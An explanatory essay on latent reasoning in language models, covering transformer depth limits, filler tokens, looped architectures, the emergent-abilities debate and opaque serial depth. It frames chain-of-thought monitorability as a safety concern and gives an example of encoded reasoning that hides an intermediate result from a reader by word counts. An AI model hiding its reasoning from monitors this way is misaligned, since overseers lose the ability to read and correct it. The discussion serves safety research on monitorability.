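# Can latent reasoning in language models cause sudden jumps in capability?

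## Latent reasoning and the argument that it could cause jumps

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model performs in its internal activations, without writing the steps as readable text. Language models usually work through hard problems with a chain of thought (CoT), a series of intermediate steps that the model writes as text before its answer. Researchers usually measure a model's latent reasoning by how well it does at no-CoT answering, where it must answer immediately without writing any steps.

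OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without a written chain of thought improves as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some changes of architecture. Developers track this partly for safety reasons, since they can read a written chain for signs of misbehaviour but cannot read activations in the same way. Another concern is that latent reasoning might improve suddenly and cause a jump in a model's general capability.

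### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, a step called attention, and then transforms each vector separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs through the layers again to produce the next.

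For attention, every layer computes a key vector and a value vector for each token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The computation for a later token can therefore use intermediate results from earlier tokens, but each layer can only read results from the same layer and pass them to higher layers. Results from the top layers can reach the bottom layers only through the tokens the model generates.

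The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops to answer. A hop is one step of looking up or deriving a fact, and each hop after the first uses the fact from the one before. Here, the first hop finds that Tesla died at 86, and the second finds that element 86 is radon. A model that is allowed to write out its steps first writes something like "Tesla died at 86." The number 86 is then in its input when it has to name the element, so it can use all its layers for the one remaining lookup.

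A model that must answer at once has to do both lookups in one pass through its layers. Some layers must work out that Tesla died at 86, and later layers must identify element 86 as radon. If the age emerges only near the last layer, too few layers remain to find the element. The model could also get the age wrong by subtracting only the years. Tesla was born in July 1856 and died in January 1943, so that method gives 87, the atomic number of francium.

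In a network of L layers, the longest chain of dependent operations behind an immediate answer is about L layers long, whatever the length of the question. If the model first writes T tokens, the chain can be up to L × (T + 1) layers long. With fifty layers and twenty written tokens, the maximum is 1,050 layers instead of 50. The longest such chain between two readable points is called the opaque serial depth. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that idealised transformers that must answer immediately cannot solve any problem outside a certain complexity class, which probably doesn't include solving linear equations (Quanta Magazine, *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*). The proof concerns solving every instance correctly, so a real model may still solve many particular cases.

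### What does not count

A correct immediate answer is weak evidence of latent reasoning, because a model can produce one in simpler ways, most simply by recall. Answering "What is element 86?" takes one lookup. Some questions that seem to need two lookups need little more than one. In "Where was the first US president born?", the phrase "the first US president" is so common that it works as another name for Washington.

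Shortcuts, such as memorised associations, let a model reach the right answer without the intermediate steps, and they are harder to rule out. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together many times in training, or may guess a frequent host, and so answer correctly without working out the year, 1984. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The Tesla question has the same problem, since models trained later could memorise the answer from any web page that prints the question next to "radon".

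People often confuse latent reasoning with two other phenomena, both of which concern the written text. One is a chain of thought that doesn't match the model's computation. Suppose a model writes "Tesla died at 87, so the element is radon." Radon is element 86, so something other than the written step produced the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) collects earlier evidence that such mismatches are frequent. A mismatch shows that the text is an incomplete record of the computation, but not that the hidden part had several steps, since a shortcut would explain the answer equally well.

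The other is encoded reasoning, in which ordinary-looking text carries a hidden meaning. For example, a model might write a sentence of eight words followed by one of six, then recover the number 86 by counting the words. Here the intermediate result does leave the network as tokens, and the model can use the text for any number of steps. The reasoning is hard to follow because the reader has to decode it, and a model could develop encoded reasoning with hardly any increase in what it computes between tokens.

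### Three forms of latent reasoning

The basic form happens within one forward pass, as in the immediate answer to the Tesla question, and the number of layers limits it.

Filler tokens partly loosen that limit. These tokens contain no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or a count up from one, and are placed between the question and the answer. Each one gives the layers another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the keys and values stored there. This allows more computation in parallel but not a longer chain of steps, because the filler doesn't carry any result back to the first layer. For the Tesla question, filler might help the network find the age more reliably by looking it up at several positions, but the element would still have to be found in higher layers.

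Changes to the architecture can lengthen the chain. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, a design engineers call recurrent depth. Raschka, who writes explanations of language-model design, describes two openly available examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its input through 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192. Looping matters especially for the two-hop problem. If Tesla's age emerges only near the top layer in the first round, the layers that hold facts about elements can use it in the second. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looping, though OpenAI says the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

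A related design feeds a continuous vector back in as the next input, in place of a written token. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes each step as a dense vector or a transformation of the hidden states. The model's last layers still pass information back to its first layers, but nobody can read it. The vector can also carry much more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state has thousands of numbers. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this token bottleneck among the main inefficiencies of ordinary generation. The popular name for reasoning in such unreadable forms is "neuralese" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

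### Where the reasoning happens now

Researchers disagree about how much of today's reasoning is latent already, written steps or no written steps.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should study hidden states by default and treat the text as only a partial view of them. Wang separates three things that most experiments change together, namely the content of the written steps, the path of the hidden states, and the amount of serial computation. If reasoning depends on the content of the text, altering a written step should alter the answer, and an equal amount of meaningless text should not help. If it depends only on the amount of computation, any use of the same amount should work about as well. If it depends on the hidden states, signs of the answer should appear in them before they appear in the text, and changing the hidden states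 directly should change the result.

Wang thinks the existing literature favours the view that reasoning happens in hidden states. Written chains of thought are often unfaithful, and probes can predict from the activations whether an answer will be right before the model has finished writing the relevant reasoning. Steering a small number of internal features can also improve accuracy without any chain of thought. Wang grants that there is also evidence for the rival explanations. On some tasks, filler tokens keep much of the benefit of written steps, as expected if the benefit comes from the added computation.

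Wang then compared methods using the same amount of computation. On school-level word problems (GSM8K-Platinum), methods that act on hidden states beat the best alternative by 1.9 points of accuracy. Methods that act on the text led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering set arranged so that success depended on an explicit retrieval plan. On harder problems from the MATH set, using more computation for search led by 3.4 points, and no method was clearly best at code-writing. In a more direct test on the word problems, preserving the key hidden states while corrupting the text did less damage than the reverse, by 4.9 points. On HotpotQA, preserving the text did less damage. The margins are small, and the HotpotQA result is unsurprising because the set-up makes the plan part of the task. The experiments support a milder claim than the title. Wang calls the latent view a default working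 hypothesis, to be dropped if studies that match computation keep finding that acting on the text has more effect, or that extra computation alone produces the same gains.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a transformer must pass through the text at some point, because information can move from later layers to earlier ones only through written tokens. For hard enough tasks, the model therefore needs the chain of thought as working memory. They distinguish this need from a propensity to think out loud, which a model might lose through training.

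They acknowledge that although some reasoning must appear in the text, the incriminating part might not, and people might be unable to understand what does appear. The most serious harms also may not require difficult reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write it out, and architectures that reason in continuous vectors could remove the need altogether.

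The two positions are more compatible than they sound. In the written answer to the Tesla question, both lookups happen in the activations, and the text only carries "86" from one to the other. In that sense, most of the reasoning is latent even there. Changing the written 86 to 79 before the model continues would test whether it relies on the text. It would answer "gold" if it used the written number and "radon" if it didn't. On a question this easy, a strong model could give either answer. Korbak and colleagues' argument that sufficiently long reasoning must pass through the text still applies to a problem with hundreds of dependent steps, and Wang's results on word problems don't refute it. But the argument doesn't specify how long is "sufficiently long", and latent reasoning would raise that threshold.

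### The argument for jumps

The case that latent reasoning could cause sudden jumps in capability needs three premises:

1. Models can do multi-step work internally.
2. The amount they can do this way can rise abruptly.
3. Such a rise changes what models can do overall, even though they could have written the steps out.

The premise that models do multi-step work internally would be false if their successes without chain of thought were only recall and shortcuts. Researchers can check this by teaching a model invented facts, which its earlier training cannot have linked, and asking it to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments of this kind showing that models can reason latently, so the open question is how much latent reasoning they can do.

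Even if a model does a lot of latent reasoning, that ability may not have appeared suddenly. There are reasons to think a sudden increase is possible. A model can do a two-hop lookup only if the first hop finishes early enough for the second, so a model that learns a general way to chain lookups might become able to answer many questions at once. Looped models could also improve suddenly, because a developer can double their depth without adding layers. But Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers found only small further gains beyond two passes, and that the extra passes made training less stable. OpenAI also links reasoning without a chain of thought to text prediction, which tends to improve smoothly with scale. This suggests that latent reasoning grows gradually too, unless the relationship between the two has a threshold. The premise that latent reasoning can increase suddenly fails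 if it rises steadily on every measure, excluding those whose scoring makes gradual progress look like a jump.

The premise about overall capability is the least obvious. A model that can write the intermediate step "86" already reaches the answer "radon", and learning to do so without writing that step only saves a few tokens. If all gains were like that, no-CoT scores could jump while scores with written reasoning stayed the same, and the premise would be false.

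Better latent reasoning could still cause a jump in models that write out their steps, because every written step comes out of a forward pass. A model that gets more done per pass may write better steps, and long chains magnify small differences. If a task takes 100 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so it underestimates models that check their work. Better latent reasoning could also help on problems whose intermediate results are hard to put into words, or when there is no time to write.

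The objection about writing does not apply to what a model can do without leaving a readable trace. A sudden gain in latent reasoning could greatly expand these abilities without changing the model's best scores, so a developer who tracked only those scores would miss it.

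## What counts as a discontinuity

Whether latent reasoning rises abruptly depends partly on the variable it is plotted against, such as training steps, model size or date. The same capability can jump on one graph and rise steadily on another. Some ways of scoring a test also make steady progress look like a jump.

### Training steps, scale and dates

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. A jump in training means an ability appears between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such jumps in Pythia, an open family of small language models. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their random seed, the number that determines a network's random starting values.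 On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability that a model gave the correct token stayed very low at first, then rose sharply between two checkpoints. The timing of this jump varied from run to run, and it came earlier on average in larger models.

Scale means a model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers look for jumps with scale by comparing finished models from one family. A sudden gain during training may not show up in this comparison. For example, all ten Pythia runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the repetition task, so the finished models look alike even though each learned it suddenly. A broad ability may also consist of many narrow skills that a model learns suddenly but at different times, so the average score rises smoothly.

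AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of technology, measures a jump in progress over calendar time by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, the quantity has made 100 years of progress in five years, a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a bit over five years.

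Capability can jump from one date to the next even if it rises smoothly with scale, because a developer may suddenly spend much more on training. Anthropic tracks its models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line for earlier models. That line rose about 13.6 points a year, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was about one point above the line. If Mythos Preview was a much larger model, as outside observers suspected, its score may have been normal for its size.

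Scores can also improve over time without more training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best scores attainable with a given amount of training compute, using about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier generations of models predicted the best scores of later ones with errors below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, however, the score attainable with the same compute kept rising. A looped architecture could similarly raise the no-CoT scores attainable with a given amount of compute.

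### The dispute over emergent abilities

Most of the debate about jumps in language models' capability has been about scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of cases from published results. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion.

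Larger models have succeeded at some tasks where failure had looked permanent. GPT-3 did no better than chance at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective caused the failure. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting has also been listed as an emergent ability, because writing out steps beat answering immediately only once models reached roughly 100 billion parameters.

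The thresholds varied between models, however. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) had not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with size. If the scorer gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right, the expected score is about p^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. If the scorer counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about L × (1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises.

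"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only a fully correct answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump with model size. When the same outputs were rescored by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of them appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, either an exact match with the target text or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model rates the right option most likely. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 30% to 49% gains nothing, but at 51% it gets full marks. Replacing the multiple-choice score with a continuous measure removed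 the jumps they had identified in LaMDA. They also deliberately produced jumps in small image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss, a continuous measure of how little probability they give to the right text, improved even at sizes where the usual scores stayed near chance. But they thought this did not explain why the scores rose sharply at a particular size, or let anyone predict that size. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the reply did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that the analysis had produced some of the reported emergent abilities, but they did not rule out real ones.

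### Five hidden steps and one answer

The same arithmetic applies to latent reasoning. Suppose a question takes five hidden steps, like the Tesla question with three more lookups, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p. It then answers correctly with probability p^5. The table shows how the probability of a correct answer changes with the number of steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Two steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
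|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |

This steep curve reflects a real change for a user who needs the whole answer. Someone who asks for the element gets either "radon" or a wrong answer, and four correct hidden lookups out of five don't help them. A model that is right 17% of the time is useless for many jobs where one that is right 59% of the time would help, as long as someone can check its answers. But the steepness doesn't show that something sudden happened inside the model, because anyone who knew p at each size could have predicted the whole curve.

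The curve is also less abrupt than it looks. If p rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in compute, from 50% to 90%, accuracy on five-step questions goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Accuracy roughly doubles each time, which is fast but predictable. It looks like a sudden jump only if the models in between are missing. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had such a gap, since the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

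Partial credit is harder to give for latent reasoning than for addition. The digits of a sum appear in the output, so a researcher can count the wrong ones. Latent steps produce no text to mark, and the answer may be a single token. The researcher can measure the probability the model gave to the right answer, but if that requires five steps, each with probability p of being correct, the result is p^5, which follows the same steep curve. The logarithm is more useful because log(p^5) = 5 × log(p), so it changes in proportion to the logarithm for one step, however many steps the question has.

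The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that errors are independent. A model that can recall one fact about Tesla can probably recall others, which would make its accuracy higher than p^5. The model may also run out of layers before the last step. Wei and colleagues suggested that a task with more sequential steps might need a deeper network. This could produce a true threshold, because better performance on the early steps would not help until the network was deep enough for the last one.

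Small tests can hide progress when accuracy is low. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time answers about 1% of five-step questions correctly. On a 100-question test, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting none right. It would then score zero, the same as a model that cannot do any of the steps, and the next model's score would look like a sudden jump. The test would need about 300 questions to give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model scored above chance.

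In multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score for guessing. With four options and 100 questions, a guesser gets about 25 right, give or take four. A true improvement from 25% to 28% would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

### Jumps under continuous measures

Scoring does not explain every threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so loss can be used to compare models that differ in both size and amount of training. Scores improved from the start on eight tests, but on the other four, which covered exam questions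 and mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

On the exam questions, Du and colleagues found the same threshold with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25% scores (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores fell but never went below 0.75, so this early improvement could come simply from being less confident in wrong answers.

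This is good evidence against the view that metrics create all thresholds, but scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. Extrapolating from weaker models would have wrongly predicted no progress, while testing every checkpoint would have shown the improvement beginning. The models wrote out their steps on the word problems, so only the exam results concern immediate answers.

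Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance can also produce jumps. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer sums and a group that did badly. The share of successful runs and the average score grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

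Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so they cannot see these groups. Suppose 45% of runs would succeed at one size and 55% at the next. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 30% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, and would probably report a jump. The difference between those two models would be real, but size would have only a small effect on the chance of success. Zhao and colleagues still found the groups when they measured each model's loss on its worst-predicted token, so harsh scoring did not create them.

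They also found two groups of runs in a larger language model. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values, then continued training it on a mix of news and exam questions, with 80 seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some runs stayed near 0% on the MMLU exam benchmark and others scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so most of the gap came from learning to answer in the right format. Du and colleagues found a threshold on MMLU, among other tests, so that threshold may not reflect a sudden gain in reasoning.

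One abrupt change in the addition experiment depended on the network's size. A group of highly successful runs appeared as soon as the models had three layers, while one-layer models failed however wide they were. But most runs succeeded only in even larger models, so a developer who trained only one model of each size would probably have put the threshold too high. The result is relevant to latent reasoning, which also depends on depth.

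Jumps during training can also reverse. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of the open model OLMo3-32B simple arithmetic problems, with examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3. The next problem was 68 − 60, so a model that followed the pattern would answer 4 and one that did the subtraction would answer 8. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The model's loss and its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable over this period. Anyone who compared only the last two checkpoints would see a large jump, although the model had already shown the ability 40 billion tokens before the last one.

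Wen and colleagues saw similar swings on two-hop questions. They gave the model about a hundred biographical facts about an unnamed historical figure, then asked for the person's name or for a further fact, such as who their doctor was. For one figure, the model made the first hop reliably, naming the person about 90% of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onwards, but its accuracy on the further facts swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. On tests with fixed answer options, the swings also appeared in the model's probabilities, so scoring does not explain them.

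*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous measures, which occur within single training runs. The evidence for real jumps is therefore stronger during training than between model sizes, where an apparent jump could be due to chance because each size is trained only once.

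### A definition that can be tested

Whether a result counts as a discontinuity can depend on which trend researchers compare it with. Assuming linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts found eleven jumps of at least ten years' progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876. There were none when the trend was a hyperbolic curve, which allows growth to accelerate more sharply. Researchers therefore need to choose the curve before they see the new result.

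*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test for whether a jump comes from the scoring. Researchers score a benchmark both pass-fail and with a continuous measure, fit a curve to the models below the threshold, and predict the scale at which the pass-fail score will rise sharply. If the prediction is right, the jump came from the scoring. A break in the continuous measure would be evidence of a real discontinuity. Such forecasts can work from small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which continuous measures made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute.

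A discontinuity in latent reasoning can be defined as a rise in no-CoT performance, along a stated axis, that is well above the forecast from a trend fixed in advance. Both a pass-fail score and a continuous measure must show this rise. Its size is how much earlier the performance arrives than the trend forecast, in training steps, multiples of compute or months.

Suppose three models answer five-step questions without a chain of thought, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. They answer 1%, 3% and 8% correctly, which corresponds to per-step accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60%. If that trend continues, the next model should reach 70% per step and answer 17% of the questions correctly. That would more than double the previous score, but it would not be a discontinuity. A score of 59% would mean 90% per step, which the trend predicts only after another hundredfold increase in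 compute. The jump would be equivalent to that increase, provided it also appeared in the continuous measure. On the simple model above, the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer would be about −0.5, against a forecast of −1.8.

How large a jump should count is a matter of judgement. AI Impacts looks for jumps of at least ten years of progress. That threshold may suit ships and bridges, but it is far too high for language models, where even a one-year jump would be a large surprise. Researchers should set the threshold in advance and in absolute terms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) first defined emergence relative to each run's best score, but dropped that definition after unusual results late in training distorted it. Under a fixed criterion, 30 small transformers with identical settings acquired the same copying ability anywhere between steps 5,650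 and 7,400.

A rise during training should also last through later checkpoints, given the reversals Wen and colleagues found. For a jump between model sizes, training each size with several random seeds would help rule out luck, but this is rarely affordable for the largest models.

The two measures may give different results. If the pass-fail score exceeds its forecast but the continuous measure stays on trend, users may have gained a lot, but the cause is probably the scoring or a poor forecast. A jump that appears only in the continuous measure is easier to miss. If a model's chance of getting each step right jumps from 30% to 50%, its accuracy on ten-step questions rises only from almost zero to 0.1%, which a test of 100 questions would probably not detect. A continuous measure could reveal the change before it made any difference to users.

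## How much serial computation fits between written tokens

The number of steps that fit into one forward pass limits latent reasoning, and a sudden rise in that limit is one way latent reasoning could improve suddenly. Complexity theorists have studied the limit by proving what transformers cannot compute in one pass, and safety researchers have tried to estimate it for particular models.

### Wide but shallow

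When a transformer processes a 1,000-token prompt, each layer works on all 1,000 tokens at the same time. A single pass can involve trillions of multiplications, but most of them do not depend on each other's results. Chips can do many independent operations at once, which makes transformers practical to train at huge scale.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that idealised transformers that must answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class is defined in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit from other bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their size grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which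 check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on.

TC⁰ includes useful problems such as multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. It probably excludes solving linear equations, general planning, and checking whether an arbitrary grammar can generate a given sentence.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a tighter limit for transformers that round every number to a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. With a fixed number of layers, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates. Such circuits cannot determine whether most of the bits in a long string are ones.

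The 2022 proof allows more numerical precision, with the number of bits growing with the logarithm of the input length. The hard problems above are widely believed to lie outside TC⁰, but this is unproven. Apart from the restriction to exact solutions, the biggest limitation is that the theorems are asymptotic. For each hard problem, a given transformer must start to fail at some input length, but the theorems don't give that length, so a model with 60 layers might solve small systems of equations easily.

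### What written steps add

Li and colleagues also proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, each written token can record the value of one gate, which the model can look up later. If the number of steps can grow as a power of the input length, such a transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

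They then trained transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which a shallow network can do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for the simplest version. The other three, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, probably need serial work. On these, models without written steps needed a great many layers or failed completely, while models with written steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

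*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, concludes that, in theory, a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds more if it is as long as the input. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the logarithm is about ten. Ten yes-or-no tokens have only 1,024 possible contents, so a wide circuit could try them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. A chain of 1,000 tokens has far too many possible contents for this to work.

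### What a few more layers buy

These limits assume that depth stays fixed while inputs grow, but developers can add layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how many layers some serial-looking problems need.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups 1,024 times and asks where each cup ended up. Following the shuffles one at a time takes 1,024 steps. But two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, leaving 512 after one round, 256 after two and one after ten. This method works for anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can track.

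Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for a sequence of n tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 29 layers can handle 64 tokens and 61 layers can handle 16,384, so roughly doubling the depth here allows a sequence 256 times longer.

A similar method can check whether a path connects two points in a network. A path of up to eight links exists if some midpoint lies within four links of both ends, so each round doubles the length of path the model can check. With 32 layers, this works for networks of up to 128 points. But the proof also uses n³ filler tokens for a network of n points, or about two million for 128 points.

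Checking for a path resembles multi-hop reasoning over facts stated in the prompt. It is less like the Tesla question, where the model has to recall the facts from its weights. For that question, the model can't do the second lookup until it has finished the first, unless it looks up the elements for many possible ages in advance.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a version of the cup problem and recorded the longest sequence on which the best run at each size was at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the proof. On the fitted line, 6 layers handle about 23 shuffles, 12 layers about 55 and 24 layers about 310. Widening the network helped much less, with each doubling of a six-layer model's width adding only about seven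 shuffles. Matching the 12-layer model would take a width of about 11,000 instead of 512, if the trend held that far.

A modest change in depth can greatly increase what a model can do without writing. If a developer's next model had twice as many layers, its no-CoT performance on such tasks could seem to jump between release dates. The change would not be a discontinuity with respect to depth, since the fitted line predicts it. Pairing doesn't work for every problem. Under standard conjectures, a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length is still too few to solve linear equations or evaluate arbitrary circuits.

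### What extra positions add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a fixed-depth transformer with enough filler tokens can solve every problem in TC⁰. It still can't solve any problem outside that class.

The proof assigns one filler token to each combination the model must check. Suppose the prompt lists which of 30 people know each other, and the question is whether any three of them all know each other. With 30³ = 27,000 filler tokens, each token can check one trio, and a later layer can check whether any token found such a trio. For 60 people, the model needs 216,000 filler tokens but the same number of layers.

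Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) checked whether such results depend on details of the idealised model in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. They found that attention type and vector width don't affect what a padded transformer can solve, as long as the vectors hold enough bits to tell positions apart. Depth and numerical precision do affect it. With a fixed number of bits per number, a fixed-depth transformer with padding can solve only the problems in AC⁰.

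Filler should therefore help most with problems that split into many independent checks, and least with long chains of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal say that practical attempts to use padding have had mixed results.

Looping adds the depth that filler lacks. In theory, filler combined with a slowly growing number of loops is enough to solve every problem that parallel computers can solve efficiently. Written reasoning is still more powerful under the usual conjectures, because the chain of thought can be as long as the problem requires. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), describes a proof that m loops can reproduce m written steps when each step is fully determined by what came before. But the construction also uses m extra token positions and wider vectors, so it doesn't rely on looping alone.

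### Measuring the longest hidden chain

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't give a figure for any particular model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a way to calculate one. They consider counting layers too vague, because engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer.

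They treat the model as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a computation is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs. The circuit must be of reasonable size, because otherwise a huge lookup table would make every computation look shallow. The researchers then mark some points, such as input and output tokens, as readable. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable points.

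Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function to the result. That makes 2 operations in a row.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights, which counts as 1 because it can do them all at once. Adding the four products in pairs takes 2 more, and applying the function takes 1, for a total of 4.
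- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds the products in pairs, which takes 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Because pairs of numbers can be added in parallel, summing 1,000 numbers adds only ten to the depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters and 26 layers, has a depth of at most 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At its maximum of 32,768 tokens, the limit is 4,490. The figures for the 4-billion and 12-billion models are 6,206 and 8,754, and the figure for the 27-billion model, which has 62 layers, is 11,662. The length of the text has little effect, since doubling it with filler tokens would add only 8 to the smallest model's depth, or less than 0.2%.

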